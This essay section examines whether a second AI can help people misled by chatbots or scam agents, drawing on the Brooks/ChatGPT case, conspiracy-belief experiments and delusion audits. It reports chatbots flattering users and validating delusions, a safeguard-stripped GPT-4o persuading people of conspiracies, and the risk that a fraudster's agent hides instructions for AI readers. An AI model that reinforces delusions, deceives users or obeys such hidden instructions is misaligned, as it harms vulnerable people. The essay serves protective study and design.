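### Why a fresh conversation can judge differently

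Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares a chatbot to an improvising actor because its replies depend on the earlier messages. After two weeks of a thriller-like conversation about world-changing mathematics, another discovery fits the story much better than advice to get some sleep. Gemini received the whole story in a single message and had no earlier replies to stay consistent with.

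The New York Times tested this explanation by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from Brooks's conversation, each shorter than 20 messages, and asking them to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The version of Gemini in this test may have differed from the one Brooks used, but the result suggests that Gemini helped him because he had started a new conversation with it, not because it had better judgement than ChatGPT.

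The newspaper asked the models to continue the conversation, not to assess it. An AI that is given the transcript and told to look for errors has no role to maintain in the story. It should therefore be more critical, but the newspaper didn't test this.

A new chat with the same chatbot may not be a fresh start, because ChatGPT can draw on its memory of earlier chats. To get a fresh start, the user would have to turn memory off or switch to another company's chatbot. Adler wants companies to nudge users towards new chats during long sessions, but this would work only if the story from the old chat didn't carry over into the new one.

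404 Media reports on a study in which researchers posed as a user with delusions. The safer models, including the newest GPT model and Claude, became more cautious as the chats went on. Gemini was among the least safe, so a family who chose it because it had helped Brooks could be making a mistake.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

One case can't show how often a second AI would help. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether an AI can correct a firmly held belief. It studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence in their own words, then rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and instructed to change their minds.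 The others talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

In the first of the two main experiments, the conversation about the theory reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated one. Afterwards, 27.4% of participants who had discussed their theory rated it as more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of the others. The second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. When the researchers followed up with the first experiment's participants after ten days and after two months, belief had not significantly recovered. A substantial effect remained even assuming that everyone who didn't respond had returned to their original belief.

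A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and the other as misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, and the AI did not significantly weaken their belief in it. This suggests that a second AI might not make people doubt an online partner who is genuine, but there were too few such cases to rely on.

To find out what makes the conversations work, the same researchers later ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*).

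| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | The usual conversation | 10.9 |
| First | An AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | A notice that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | A conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | An AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
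| Second | The usual conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | A single message about their theory | 11.8 |
| Second | A conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, though the study could have missed differences of less than six or seven points. In the second, a single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People whose AI worked harder at building rapport did not change their minds more.

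These results weaken the objection that the user would come to depend on the second AI too. An AI that only has to send one factual message can be brief and impersonal, giving the user little to become attached to. The man with the nurse, for example, wouldn't need another AI companion that messaged him every night.

### When one AI misleads and another corrects

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea more directly. In the first of its four experiments, 1,092 people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. People thought the AI that promoted the theory had stronger arguments and was more collaborative.

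The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and had another copy of the model rebut its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, the correction also brought belief below its starting level. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government used aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, rose to 99% after the deception, and fell to 10% after the correction.

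The false beliefs were only minutes old, however, and the researchers had just told participants that the first AI had lied. No group heard this without also having the second conversation, so we can't tell how much the second AI added. The first AI also had no chance to reply, whereas ChatGPT could respond every time Brooks brought it a doubt.

The experiment also gives critics some evidence, because people's trust in generative AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after they talked with the AI that argued against the conspiracy theory. An AI that corrects a false belief might therefore make someone more likely to believe the next chatbot. But the study had no group that talked about an unrelated topic, so the increase may have come from talking to a capable AI about anything.

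### Why a belief without a relationship may be easier to shift

Someone who stops believing that the moon landing was faked loses an opinion and perhaps some pride, but the man with the nurse would lose his fiancée, and she would write to him the next morning to ask what was wrong. In the 2024 experiments, the AI's effect was smaller among people who said their conspiracy theory mattered more to their worldview, falling to 5.8 points at the highest level of importance. The 2026 experiment with a control group found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance. Neither study measured attachment, and no participant had to give up someone they talked to every day.

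The AI also has less evidence about a private relationship. Its training covered the moon landing extensively but included nothing about the nurse. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to newer theories, but these still concern public events. A second AI can point out that the nurse's story resembles known scams and suggest ways to check it, such as searching for other uses of her photographs. Brooks's discoveries were new too, but they depended on mathematics and cryptography, which Gemini's training had covered extensively.

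In the 2026 study, the AI had a smaller effect on people who thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak. These people may have been harder to persuade from the start, but the weak arguments may also have made them more resistant, which is another reason for a relative not to begin with poor evidence.

### Can software notice without being asked?

Brooks chose to consult Gemini, but many people who trust an agent won't look for a second opinion. Automatic detection could reach them. So far it is least reliable for people like the man with the nurse, since none of the filters Gressel and colleagues tested recognised romance-baiting.

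When Google added AI scam detection to its Messages app in 2025, the feature checked only conversations with numbers outside the user's contacts. This limits how much private conversation the software examines, but the man probably saved the nurse's number months ago, so the feature would skip their messages. A high detection rate for fake delivery notices or messages from strangers wouldn't show that a product could help him. Developers would need to test it on whole relationships, including genuine long-distance ones, and report how often it wrongly accused an honest partner.

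A chatbot's provider has an easier task, because it already has access to the conversation. According to Adler, OpenAI had software that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but hadn't connected it to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI's support team didn't make up for this. When Brooks wrote to them about the harm, some of the replies offered advice on personalisation settings.

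A provider could also pass the warning to the chatbot itself. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested this by scoring the delusional language in a user's latest message and adding the score to the chatbot's instructions. This made the chatbot less likely to reinforce the delusions, but the user was played by another AI, whereas the trial of real-time disclosures by Smith and colleagues used human participants.

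### Reviewing the transcript

A detector that checks one message at a time can miss the problem. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that every reply may look benign while the whole conversation shows the user losing touch with reality. This is the main argument for having a separate AI review the entire transcript.

At least one website, Is My AI Alive, already offers such a review. Its *How the Analysis Works* explains that the user pastes in a conversation, and a simple program in the browser looks for signs of a crisis and shows helplines before anything is sent. An AI then labels patterns in the messages, such as a chatbot using dense technical language to call the user's ideas revolutionary. Some of the categories come from the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues. The site publishes its code and instructions, and acknowledges that it hasn't measured whether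 different reviewers would agree on the categories it added. It offers no evidence that the analysis changes anyone's mind.

A reviewer may flatter the user too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, quotes a rater who said GPT-5 "redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". McGill University describes a test in which a user was on the way to the top of London's tallest building to share a message with the world, and Gemini wished them "profound clarity". False reassurance from a reviewer could be worse than no review, because the man would then have two AIs telling him to trust the nurse.

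He could also get the answer he wants by leaving out facts. If he asks whether to lend his fiancée money for an operation, without mentioning that they have never met, even a careful AI may discuss interest rates rather than fraud. Sharing the full transcript prevents this, but it exposes intimate messages to another company and gives the second AI the story that drew in Gemini and Claude. A fraudster's agent could also hide instructions in its messages for any AI that reads them.

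### A design that meets most of the objections

The man and his sister could divide the review into two parts. They would first agree on a short, neutral description of the situation, including that he has never met the nurse and that she has asked for $8,000. They would then give it to an AI with no memory of either of them and ask how likely the nurse's story is and what evidence would settle it, without revealing which answer they hope for. The AI would judge the claim without having read eight months of affectionate messages, much as Gemini judged Brooks's mathematics.

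They would give an AI the complete transcript to examine in a separate conversation. It would list contradictions, requests for money and checkable claims, quoting each message so the man could find it himself. The AI would have instructions to use only accurate arguments. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, a similar instruction made an AI about two thirds less effective at spreading them but did not significantly weaken its arguments against them.

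Both answers should be short written reports, not the start of new friendships. The man would read them with his sister before telling the nurse about them. The two of them would then check the most important claim without using an AI, for example by ringing the hospital where the nurse says she works. A report that finds nothing wrong should never count as proof that she is honest. A second company's AI could catch some mistakes, but chatbots with similar training can make the same mistake.

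The nurse can still attack the reports afterwards. But she couldn't easily argue that the reviewer had missed the context, as ChatGPT did about Brooks's brother, because the reviewer would have read every message. The man would decide whether to share the transcript, and he could remove names and photographs first to protect his privacy. Because sharing is voluntary, the design can't help someone who refuses to take part. Protecting them would depend on a provider's automatic checks or a bank's payment hold.

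Nobody has tested this procedure on someone attached to a deceptive agent. The most useful first experiment would slightly modify the one in which a second AI corrected the first. After the correction, researchers could let the misleading AI respond to it for half the participants, then measure everyone's belief again a week later. If the response restored the false belief, a second AI would be of little use to anyone still talking to the first.
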